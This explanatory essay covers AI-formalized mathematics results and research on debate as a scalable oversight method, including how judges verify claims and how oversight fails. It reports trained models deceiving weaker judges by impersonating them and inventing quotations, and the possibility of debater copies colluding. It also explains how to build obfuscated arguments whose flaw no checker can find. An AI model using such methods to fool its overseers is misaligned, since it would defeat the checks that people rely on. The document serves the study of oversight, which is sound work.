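OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that settle or advance long-standing problems in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. It puts the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. The model then formalized each argument in Lean. noze points out that a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. A person still has to do that checking, and noze also notes that the files described the results as "agent-reviewed" when OpenAI released them.

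The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Anthropic's counterexample of December 2026 is only five pages long, and a formal version passed the proof checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Other famous problems have also had short solutions. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who called the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture surprisingly short.

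The size of a formal statement depends much more on the concepts it uses than on the length of its proof. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026, takes only a few lines to state in Lean because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October and formalized in Lean, concerns how hard it is to approximate certain problems, so its statement needs a definition of an efficient reduction between problems.

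OpenAI also proved in September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. A formal statement of that result must define what counts as a solution and as a smooth starting flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the proof took roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. According to the company's account, quoted by Simon Willison, the agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and another model needed 17 more to formalize and verify it. The definitions in the statement would be just as long if the proof had taken much less work.

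A shared library keeps the human part small, because people can check a definition once and use it in many theorems. The organizers of a benchmark on Lean's website look for hard problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's definitions, plus perhaps "a page or so" of setup. In established mathematics, the human part will therefore probably stay small as proofs grow. New theories will need more setup, since their central objects will not be in any library.

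People can verify that a theorem is true without understanding it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discussed OpenAI's solution to a problem on which he had proved a weaker result in 2016. He presumed that the proof was correct, citing the Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it. His presumption is enough for oversight that only involves accepting or rejecting an answer. Deciding what to do with the answer may require more understanding, as with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

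### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle, 3-SAT, with n on/off switches and a list of rules. A rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting obeys the rule if at least one of those switches is in its named position. One rule might require that switch 4 is off or switch 7 is on. The question is whether some setting obeys every rule. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ settings. An algorithm from 1985 needs only about 1.618ⁿ steps (recounted in Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*), but that is still about 2^(0.69n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some fixed δ above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case.

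On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the conjecture is false, and Anthropic published another at about the same time. Both companies' algorithms count all the settings that obey the rules in 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) time. Because √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the main idea of OpenAI's paper with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The rules share switch 2. If they had no switch in common, an algorithm could count the settings that obey the rules for each group of switches separately and multiply the counts.

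OpenAI's method adds a variable, T. In the second rule, a blend replaces switch 2: (1−T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. For each setting, every rule gets a score of 1 if the setting satisfies it and 0 if not, with values in between when the blend is neither on nor off. Multiplying the scores within each setting and adding the products over all eight settings gives 5 − 2T.

- At T = 0 the puzzle is the original one, and the total is the count, 5.
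- At T = 1 the second rule reads only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, and 3 × 1 = 3.
- The total lies on a straight line. From its height of 3 and its slope of −2 at T = 1, the algorithm can work back to 5 at T = 0 without ever solving the tangled puzzle.

In a large puzzle the line becomes a curve of high degree, and the algorithm needs its height and several rates of change at multiple dial positions. The puzzle also splits only approximately, so the groups have to share short summaries of their switches. The main technical part of the sixty-page proof is a construction that keeps the computation for all of this well below 2ⁿ. Anthropic's algorithm instead turns the count into a sum over a network in which every pair of nodes is connected.

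OpenAI's Lean version covers a slightly weaker theorem than the paper's main one. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the exponent in the Lean version contains (log log n)², where the paper's contains log log n. Readers also have to check how the Lean statement defines formulas, machines and running time, because the bound allows an extra factor that is polynomial in the input length. If the encoding padded every formula to 2ⁿ symbols, exhaustive search would satisfy the bound and the theorem would be trivial.

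One day after the announcement, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, but for a weaker, still subexponential bound. The difference doesn't affect the main conclusion, because any exponent that grows more slowly than n refutes the hypothesis. Szeider did not examine the proof, and did not need to because a Lean version was available.

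Szeider also computed how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search, a figure the paper does not give. The algorithm in the main text searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. For the one in the appendix, which achieves the paper's best bound, the limit is 2^131,071 variables and clauses (rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On any formula that fits into a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm therefore does the same exhaustive search that was already available.

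Others soon made related calculations. Dias and Lima worked out where the proven running time first drops below 2ⁿ, a stricter test than whether the algorithm does anything new. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared Anthropic's proven bound with the best earlier algorithms.

| Algorithm | Computed by | Size | Below that size |
|---|---|---|---|
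| OpenAI, main text | Szeider | 2^(10^10) variables | It is exhaustive search |
| OpenAI, appendix | Szeider | 2^131,071 variables and clauses | It is exhaustive search |
| OpenAI, appendix, few rules per switch | Dias and Lima | 2^(10^9) variables and clauses | The proof guarantees no gain over exhaustive search |
| Anthropic | Majdoddin | about 2^(2.2·10^12) variables | The proof guarantees no gain over the best earlier algorithms |

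Majdoddin lowered the last figure to an estimated 2^(8.6·10^9) by improving the construction. He also proved that, in his model of the resources used, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

The formal statement omits all of this because O(...) notation leaves out constant factors. The theorem is true and its statement is faithful, but it would not help someone looking for a faster way to solve scheduling problems. Theorems about oversight protocols often leave out constant factors too, so a machine-checked proof of one would not show whether the protocol helps with work of realistic size.

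The refutation also changes less in theory than one might expect. Brunner and colleagues show that an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, can replace the refuted one for many purposes. It rules out algorithms that run in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithms are not nearly that fast. If the older conjecture holds, the factor 2^k for Vertex Cover still could not fall to 2^(k^0.99).

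### Steps without formal rules

A kernel can check a step only if rules set in advance determine whether it is valid. In the social-science paper, Lean could in principle check the algebra behind an estimator, or that the code computes the formula in the text. But it has no rule for deciding whether the sample represents the population or whether the paper controls for the right variables.

One could enter such judgements as extra axioms and let Lean check everything that follows from them. Lean's list of axioms would then show the judge exactly which claims still need a human verdict. If a million-step argument contained 1,000 such judgements and each took a minute, the judge would need about 17 hours. If one step in ten were a judgement, machine checking would remove 90% of the steps, but the rest would still take the judge about ten months of full-time work, which is far too long.

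Informal claims also cause more problems in formal logic than they do for human readers. Among a thousand plausible statements about society, some will probably contradict each other if taken literally. Human readers allow for exceptions. In Lean, a single contradiction is enough to prove any conclusion, as the fake proof of Fermat's theorem shows, and an AI system searching for a proof could find the contradiction and use it. Adding all the exceptions to the axioms would avoid this, but would make them much longer and harder to judge.

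A formal statement also cannot include a requirement that nobody thought to write down. The agent that searched hundreds of subgroups for a surprising result might attach a flawless proof that its reported statistics follow from the data. For Fermat's theorem, people fixed the goal and the three axioms before the work began. In informal research, the AI system would supply many of the assumptions itself, and the judge would have to find the doubtful ones.

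## The number of contested claims in a debate

In debate, a second AI system looks for doubtful assumptions. In the million-step argument with 1,000 judgements that no proof checker can settle, Alice asserts all 1,000, while Bob accepts 997 and objects to three. If the judge spends a minute on each contested judgement, the task takes three minutes instead of the roughly 17 hours needed to check them all.

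A contested claim is one that the debaters disagree on and the judge must settle. There can be fewer of these than claims the debaters make, or even claims they dispute along the way. In a debate down the halving tree, Alice states her conclusion and then two subclaims in every round. Bob disputes the conclusion and one subclaim per round, but the judge settles only the last dispute.

| How the judge checks a million-step argument | Claims made | Claims disputed | Claims the judge settles |
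|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every step | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Debate down the halving tree | 41 | 21 | 1 |
| Cross-examination (explained below) | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 |

Checking k contested claims takes k judgements, so the work grows only linearly with the number of claims. The chance of at least one mistake also grows. If errors are independent, a judge who is right 90% of the time will settle five claims without a mistake in only 59% of cases.

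Many protocols keep the number of contested claims at one by allowing Bob a single objection. That is enough for a proof, because one false step invalidates it. When quality is a matter of degree, though, a single objection can miss much of what matters. A research paper with a dozen minor weaknesses may deserve rejection even though none would justify it alone.

### How a dispute narrows

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a recursive debate about a large pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. The judge never reads the change.

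1. Alice submits the change. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. Alice traces the function on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right.
3. Bob picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as Alice says.
4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the production environment runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

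The judge looks up the version number and declares a winner.

This verdict depends on more than the version number. If Bob is right about the version, Alice's evidence fails, but the library function might still behave as she said. The version settles the original dispute only if both sides accept that everything else depends on it. The formal protocols guarantee this link with a rule fixed in advance, but in a real code review the debaters have to establish it themselves. Alice would do better to run the function in the production environment.

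If Alice wins, the judge learns only that one objection failed. Irving and colleagues argue that this is still evidence about the whole pull request if Bob chose his strongest objection. They compare it to judging two professional Go players by a single game, which covers one path through an enormous tree of possible moves.

Debate also needs a rule against changing the subject. In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob answers with Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice had said "Hawaii" instead of objecting, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Without this rule, the debaters could keep adding claims and never narrow the dispute.

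The last claim must also be about something the judge can inspect. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. In the social-science case, the agent's logs could settle a dispute about how many statistics it computed, if the agent couldn't edit them.

### What ideal debaters can settle

In Irving and colleagues' analysis, each turn of a debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle harder questions. Alone, the judge can settle problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If Alice may present evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP. If Bob may then reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply, which is harder still. With a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE.

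This result is usually written DEBATE = PSPACE. Debate cannot settle more than PSPACE, because an algorithm can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn, storing only the current line. Debate can settle everything in PSPACE by repeatedly halving a program's run. A program with 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, so it can run for at most about 2^1000 steps before it repeats a state. About 1,000 rounds of halving reduce such a run to a single step.

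The judge settles only one contested claim in this debate, but may have to read 1,000 midpoints of 1,000 bits each. The theorem only bounds the judge's work by a polynomial, which could still be far too much work for a person.

### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, Alice writes out every step, Bob challenges just one, and the judge checks only that one. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) introduced the idea.

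Suppose Alice claims that the chain of eight doublings ends in 788 instead of 768, and writes 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, 192, 394, 788. Bob points to the seventh doubling, and the judge sees that twice 192 is 384, not 394. Bob would lose if he pointed to the last step, even though 788 is false, because 788 is exactly twice 394, so he has to find the step that introduced the error.

Alice must also commit to her steps before she knows which one Bob will challenge. One way to enforce this is to question a separate copy of her that has not seen the challenge. With a language model, this just means removing the earlier messages from its context.

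### How many bits the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages combined, so that the debater who is right can always force the correct verdict. The messages can be any length.

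Their bounds treat the task as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

The first bound is the circuit's depth plus one. The debaters start at the output and walk back towards the input. If Alice claims an AND gate outputs 0, she points to an input of that gate that she claims is 0. If this input comes from an OR gate and Bob claims that gate outputs 1, he points to one of its inputs that he claims is 1. The judge reads one bit per level to follow the path, and then the input bit where it ends.

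The other bound uses cross-examination and needs at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. Say Alice claims that the circuit's output is 0.

- Alice writes down the value of every gate.
- Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. (If Alice has written 1 for the output itself, he points to that instead.)
- The judge reads the number of the gate, Alice's value for it and her values for its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule.

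If the true output is 1, Alice must have written at least one bad gate, because if every gate followed from its inputs, all her values would be right, including the output. If the true output is 0, she can write the correct values, and Bob will have no bad gate to name.

Numbering a million gates takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The three values add 3 bits, for a total of 23. For a billion gates, the total would be 33 bits. The circuit's shape doesn't affect this bound, but it greatly affects the other one.

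| Circuit with about a million gates | Depth + 1 | log₂(size) + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree, 20 levels deep | 21 bits | 23 bits |
| One long chain | about a million bits | 23 bits |

A long chain of inferences therefore costs the judge nothing extra, provided that Alice writes all of it out.

The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits of a debate, where n is the length of the input, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input length. Any PSPACE problem has a debate that ends with a polynomial computation by the judge. The proof applies cross-examination to that computation by having Alice write it out and Bob challenge one gate. In the other direction, a judge who reads a·log n bits can ever look at only about n^a places, so the debate can be trimmed to polynomial length.

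When every bit of a million-bit input matters, at least about 20 queries are needed, and the theorem allows any fixed multiple of that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that such an input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, is therefore too optimistic as a general figure. If the judge's own computation took n³ gates, the bound would be 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

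A human judge would need more than 23 bits, because they would also have to know what rule gate 734,812 should follow and whether the circuit answers the right question. In the model, everyone knows the circuit in advance, but nobody has one for deciding whether a social-science paper is acceptable.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The debaters in these theorems have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives protocols in which the honest debater must be efficient too. If an AI system needs T steps to solve a problem when it does not have to convince anyone, then with cross-examination the honest debater needs only about T·log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

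One example is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice searches the literature, discards flawed studies, runs the statistics, and writes down her reason for each decision. Bob can stop her at any decision and challenge it. If he objects to her excluding a study, human raters decide only whether that study has the flaw she described.

The drawback is that Alice has to write out the full argument in a form that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2025 that, in the pull-request example, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They call this a significant sacrifice. In a recursive debate, only the parts that Bob disputes have to be spelled out.

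The constant number of judgements can also be large. People disagree about whether a study is flawed, so in one version of the protocol Alice predicts what share of raters would call it flawed, perhaps three quarters, and the judge tests her prediction by asking a sample of them. The sample size depends on K, which measures how much small shifts in the raters' opinions can affect the final result. For K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million opinions to settle one contested claim, or about 160 working years at a minute each. These constants come from the proof, and a version formalized in Lean uses different ones, so a practical protocol might need far fewer opinions.

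### What a small number takes for granted

All these results require a debater who argues for the truth. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they may share a mistake or might learn to cooperate against the judge. In either case they would contest nothing, and the debate would look the same to the judge as if the work were flawless.

The honest debater also has to locate the error. In the query-complexity model both debaters are all-powerful, so Bob can always find a bad gate if there is one. The 23-bit figure is therefore proved for ideal players. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the count stays logarithmic for debaters with limited computing power. Real debaters may know that an argument is flawed but be unable to say where, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Some protocols, including that of Li and colleagues, do not require anyone to locate the flaw, but the resources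 they need grow with sensitivity and depth.

The transcript must also be short enough to produce. An AI system can easily write a million steps, but a tree with a branching number of 100 and five levels has ten billion leaves. There may be no such transcript for expertise that the system gained from examples.

The judge has to decide the last claim correctly, because once a debate has narrowed to a single fact, nothing else can correct a mistake about it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accept that human judgement is fallible in many ways, but leave open what kinds of error a debate could tolerate.

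### Debates between real models

Debates between language models have mostly been short exchanges. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models argue about a text while the judge saw only the quotations they chose. Judges did better this way than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. The number of turns also made little difference. Much of the early benefit probably came from giving judges facts they could not see, which is easier than narrowing a dispute.

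Human judges do benefit, though they remain far from reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The experimenters balanced the human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic, but the models in the table received no such beliefs.

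| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

Consultancy did not help people at all. Votes weighted by each person's confidence reached 65%. Barnes and Christiano's target in 2020, for debates between people about tricky physics questions, was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The theorems assume that the judge is always right about the last claim. Carro and colleagues did not require their debates to end on a fact the judge could look up, so 58% probably understates what people could do with a properly narrowed dispute.

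Extra rounds seem to add little on short tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates in which one model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle and another criticized its answer. In three of the five combinations of debater and weaker judge, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two it had no effect. Two more speeches from each side after the opening positions almost never changed the verdict. On a problem this short, the critic can immediately name an input on which the program fails, which leaves no dispute to narrow.

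The two unsuccessful combinations show how the last premise can fail. Their critics were hardly better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges also checked less for themselves. In one of these combinations, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic present. It tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Reducing a dispute to one claim is of little use if the judge then takes the critic's word for it.

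Disputes between models can also multiply. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a code review in which one model reported a real bug and two or three hedged concerns. A second model, assigned to criticize the review, agreed with everything and added a speculative bug. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another review, the first model approved the code and dismissed a real bug without citing any line of the code, and the final report omitted the bug. This method scored lower than the three alternatives in the same test until the researchers rewrote the prompts.

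In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explicitly aimed to narrow the dispute. Two models that disagree on an expert-level question look for the crux, the premise or inference their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then sees an agreement or one specific dispute. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. However, the method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. Two models can also agree on the wrong answer, and the judge will then usually accept it.

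Training gives the critic its own incentive to object. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the researchers trained one model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems, as Alice, and to criticize the solutions, as Bob. A weaker model judged them, and Bob gained whatever Alice lost. When Alice was trained without a critic, it learned to deceive the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. With Bob, Alice largely stopped doing this, and its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without Bob. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

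A third turn, in which Alice answered Bob's criticism, made no difference with the normal judge. It did help when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words. Alice then became nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no third turn. This is the best evidence so far that extra rounds can make up for a weak judge, but it comes from a single extra turn, and a debate down the halving tree would take 20.

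Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. Without a word limit he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct work. Against the weakened judge he invented quotations from Alice's solution. When a critic earns its reward this way, the fact that it disputes a claim is weak evidence that the claim is wrong.

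## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

An argument is obfuscated when both debaters know it is flawed but neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* (December 2020), after more than a year of experiments with human debaters.

### The human debate experiments

In these experiments, people played the part of the AI systems. Two debaters who understood physics argued about a problem, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and a judge who knew little physics chose between them. The debaters were researchers and paid contractors. The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Later judges were screened and had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who paid attention but still needed the debate.

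The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. Others involved a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from weak points. Stricter rules, including cross-examination, helped with evasion and ambiguity, but the honest debater still could not refute some arguments.

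In *Writeup*, Barnes describes making such an argument while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was confident that without friction both jets would reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued that one jet would reach farther, using Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

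The debaters also laid out whole arguments as trees, in which the answers to several subquestions together supported the answer above them. In the dishonest trees, it was unclear at every early branch which half contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without reading every node.

The honest trees were not much simpler. Two of them had around 30 nodes each, with less than half of the tree expanded. The dishonest debater could attack such a tree without naming a false step, by claiming that each step had a small chance of error. The largest disagreement at the leaves was between about 100% and 96%. Small gaps like this are expected, because someone who is certain that one of 25 leaves is wrong, and spreads that doubt evenly, doubts each leaf by only 4%.

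A judge can hardly settle such a disagreement. The rules rewarded debaters for accurate probabilities, and a standard way to do this is to score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%. The honest debater scores 0.04 points more than the other if the claim is true, and 3.7 points less if it is false. The judge therefore has to be about 98.9% sure of the claim before the honest debater has the higher expected score. Barnes and Christiano put the requirement at 99% or more in many leaves and thought it probably unreasonable. Being 98% sure of a claim about buoyancy is high confidence for a layperson, but a judge that sure would still favour the dishonest debater.

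### How to build an obfuscated argument

The mechanism is easiest to see in pure logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend the claim that 2 + 2 = 5. She picks a statement that neither debater can check, such as "the 10^30th decimal digit of π is even", and makes two claims:

- The digit is even.
- If the digit is even, then 2 + 2 = 5.

Exactly one of these claims is false. The second is false if the digit is even, and the first is false if the digit is odd (an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false). Bob knows that Alice is wrong but has only a 50% chance of picking the false claim.

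Alice can then defend either claim X in a similar way. She takes another uncheckable statement, B, and asserts both "if B, then X" and "if 'if B, then X' is true, then X". Both new claims are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false. Each round therefore doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. After 20 rounds Alice has 1,048,576 claims, as many as the halving tree has leaves, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

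No judge would accept that a digit of π affects simple addition. For real questions, Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that produces more natural arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a relevant subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim is substantial enough to support your answer if people assume it, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
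4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer, and repeat the procedure for each part.

After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater has either found something true or collected false but relevant assumptions that easily lead to the wrong answer.

### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Nobody has published its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, and Bob knows that it is not, because computers can quickly show that a number is composite without finding a factor. One such test uses the fact that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5.

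In the version from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and claims for each one that it contains no prime factor. At most two of her claims are false, one for each prime factor. Bob knows that at least one is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number.

If the debate repeatedly halves the range, Bob has to guess at each step. The smaller factor is below 2^1024, so it takes about 1,024 halvings to reach a single candidate, and his chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 2^1024. In practice, the judge will always end up with a number that does not divide RSA-2048, as Alice said.

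Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's argument by saying that the proof that his test works contains a mistake she cannot find. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the proof is short and a judge could see that searching it for a mistake is far easier than factoring. They were concerned about pairs of arguments that look more alike.

### The arithmetic of random checking

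When nobody knows where the flaw is, the remaining option is to check steps at random. If m of N steps are flawed, each check hits a flaw with probability m/N, so finding one takes about N/m checks on average.

Guessing at every branch of a debate gives no better odds, as a variation on Alice's prime count shows. Suppose the range has 2^20 blocks, each small enough to count. Both debaters know the true total, but they can only estimate counts for most larger pieces. Alice overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 4 too high, each quarter about 2 and each eighth about 1. From then on, only one half of the current piece contains an error, and Bob has to guess the right half 17 times in a row. His chance of success is 1 in 2^17, or 1 in 131,072, which equals 8 in 2^20.

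For an argument of a million steps, at one minute per check:

| Flawed steps | Average checks to find one | Checks for a 95% chance | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 950,000 | 7.6 working years |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 100,000 | 10 | 29 | half an hour |

In the first row, the average is half of N/m because the checker never checks the same step twice. With many flaws, avoiding repeats makes almost no difference.

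A huge penalty can make up for a low chance of detection only if judges almost never reject a sound step. If Bob exposes a lie only once in a million debates, a liar facing a million-point penalty would still lose one point per debate on average. But if judges wrongly reject one sound step in 1,000, an honest Alice will receive the penalty 1,000 times as often as a dishonest Alice receives it for her single real flaw.

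### Small enough or robust enough

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it when it is wrong. Random checking can do this if the argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion could be false only if many steps were flawed. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

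"Small" here is relative to the available computing power. A million steps are too many for a person to check, but a model trained to imitate the judge could read all of them. Barnes and Christiano point out that the debaters can then write out their whole arguments, so no elaborate debate is necessary. They had hoped that debate would let a judge trust arguments far too long for anyone to write down. But they came to think that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust essentially only conclusions in the class MA. For these conclusions, someone can write out a proof of polynomial length that a judge can check quickly using random numbers.

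*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how much efficiency debate can lose when neither debater can find an argument's flaw. Suppose an AI system reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. If Bob can name the bad step, Alice expands only that one, and the debaters deal with about 2,000 steps in all. If Alice makes claims that neither of them can check, Bob may need her to expand all 1,000 steps, for a total of a million smaller ones.

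Debate is attractive because the judge has to check only a few contested claims. But that number is small only after someone has found the flaw, and it doesn't include the work of finding it. Suppose one of the 1,000 judgements in Alice's argument is wrong. Bob can keep the number of contested claims at three only if he knows roughly where the error is. If he picks three at random, his chance of including it is 0.3%, and if he contests all 1,000, the judge again faces 17 hours of work. Cross-examination doesn't change this, because it doesn't tell Bob which step to challenge.

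Barnes explained in reply to a comment that iterated amplification has a similar weakness. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and people cannot always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

The later protocols, prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) and its successor (Li and colleagues), accept robust arguments but reject any that a few wrong subclaims could overturn, even when the conclusion is true.

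### Whether dishonest arguments look different

A judge who learned to reject arguments that look obfuscated could also reject honest ones. Obfuscated arguments tend to be long, a single mistake can ruin them, and they rarely follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. Honest arguments often share all three features. For example, an expert may see the answer at once by intuition but have to build a much longer argument from simpler ideas for a layperson.

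The expert may also find the dishonest argument suspicious without being able to explain why. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might distrust an argument that used forces when using energy would be simpler. But she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics, and most judges are in that position in most fields.

The reply is stronger against factoring, where the intervals look nothing like a normal proof. One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also doubted that obfuscation is easy in general, because the liar has to spread the error thinly over many steps without contradicting herself. One of the researchers responded that factoring is harder for Bob than some other cases. If the question asks for the best design of something, for example, Alice may know that more work would find a better one, and Bob can often win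 by spending more effort. In factoring, partial progress barely helps. Nobody has shown how often real questions resemble factoring, so it is unknown how much the reply narrows the problem.

### What a failed search shows

Another reply is that if Bob looks for a flaw and finds none, his failure is evidence that the argument is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely he was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose the judge initially gives Alice's argument a 50% chance of being flawed. If Bob finds flaws 90% of the time when they exist, his failure lowers that chance to 9%. If he finds them 1% of the time, it lowers the chance only to 49.7%.

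The judge could measure how often Bob finds errors planted in ordinary arguments, but that rate is weak evidence of whether he would find a flaw in an argument Alice designed to defeat his search. Even without an adversary, a flaw can go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later.

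*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a way to test Alice instead. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If she confidently denies a factor he knows is there, he has caught her making a false claim. But she can answer that she doesn't know. That counts against her original claim only if Bob's product and the original number are equally hard to factor, and the researchers did not know how to make this kind of similarity precise for other problems. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, Bob cannot create a test question with a known answer.

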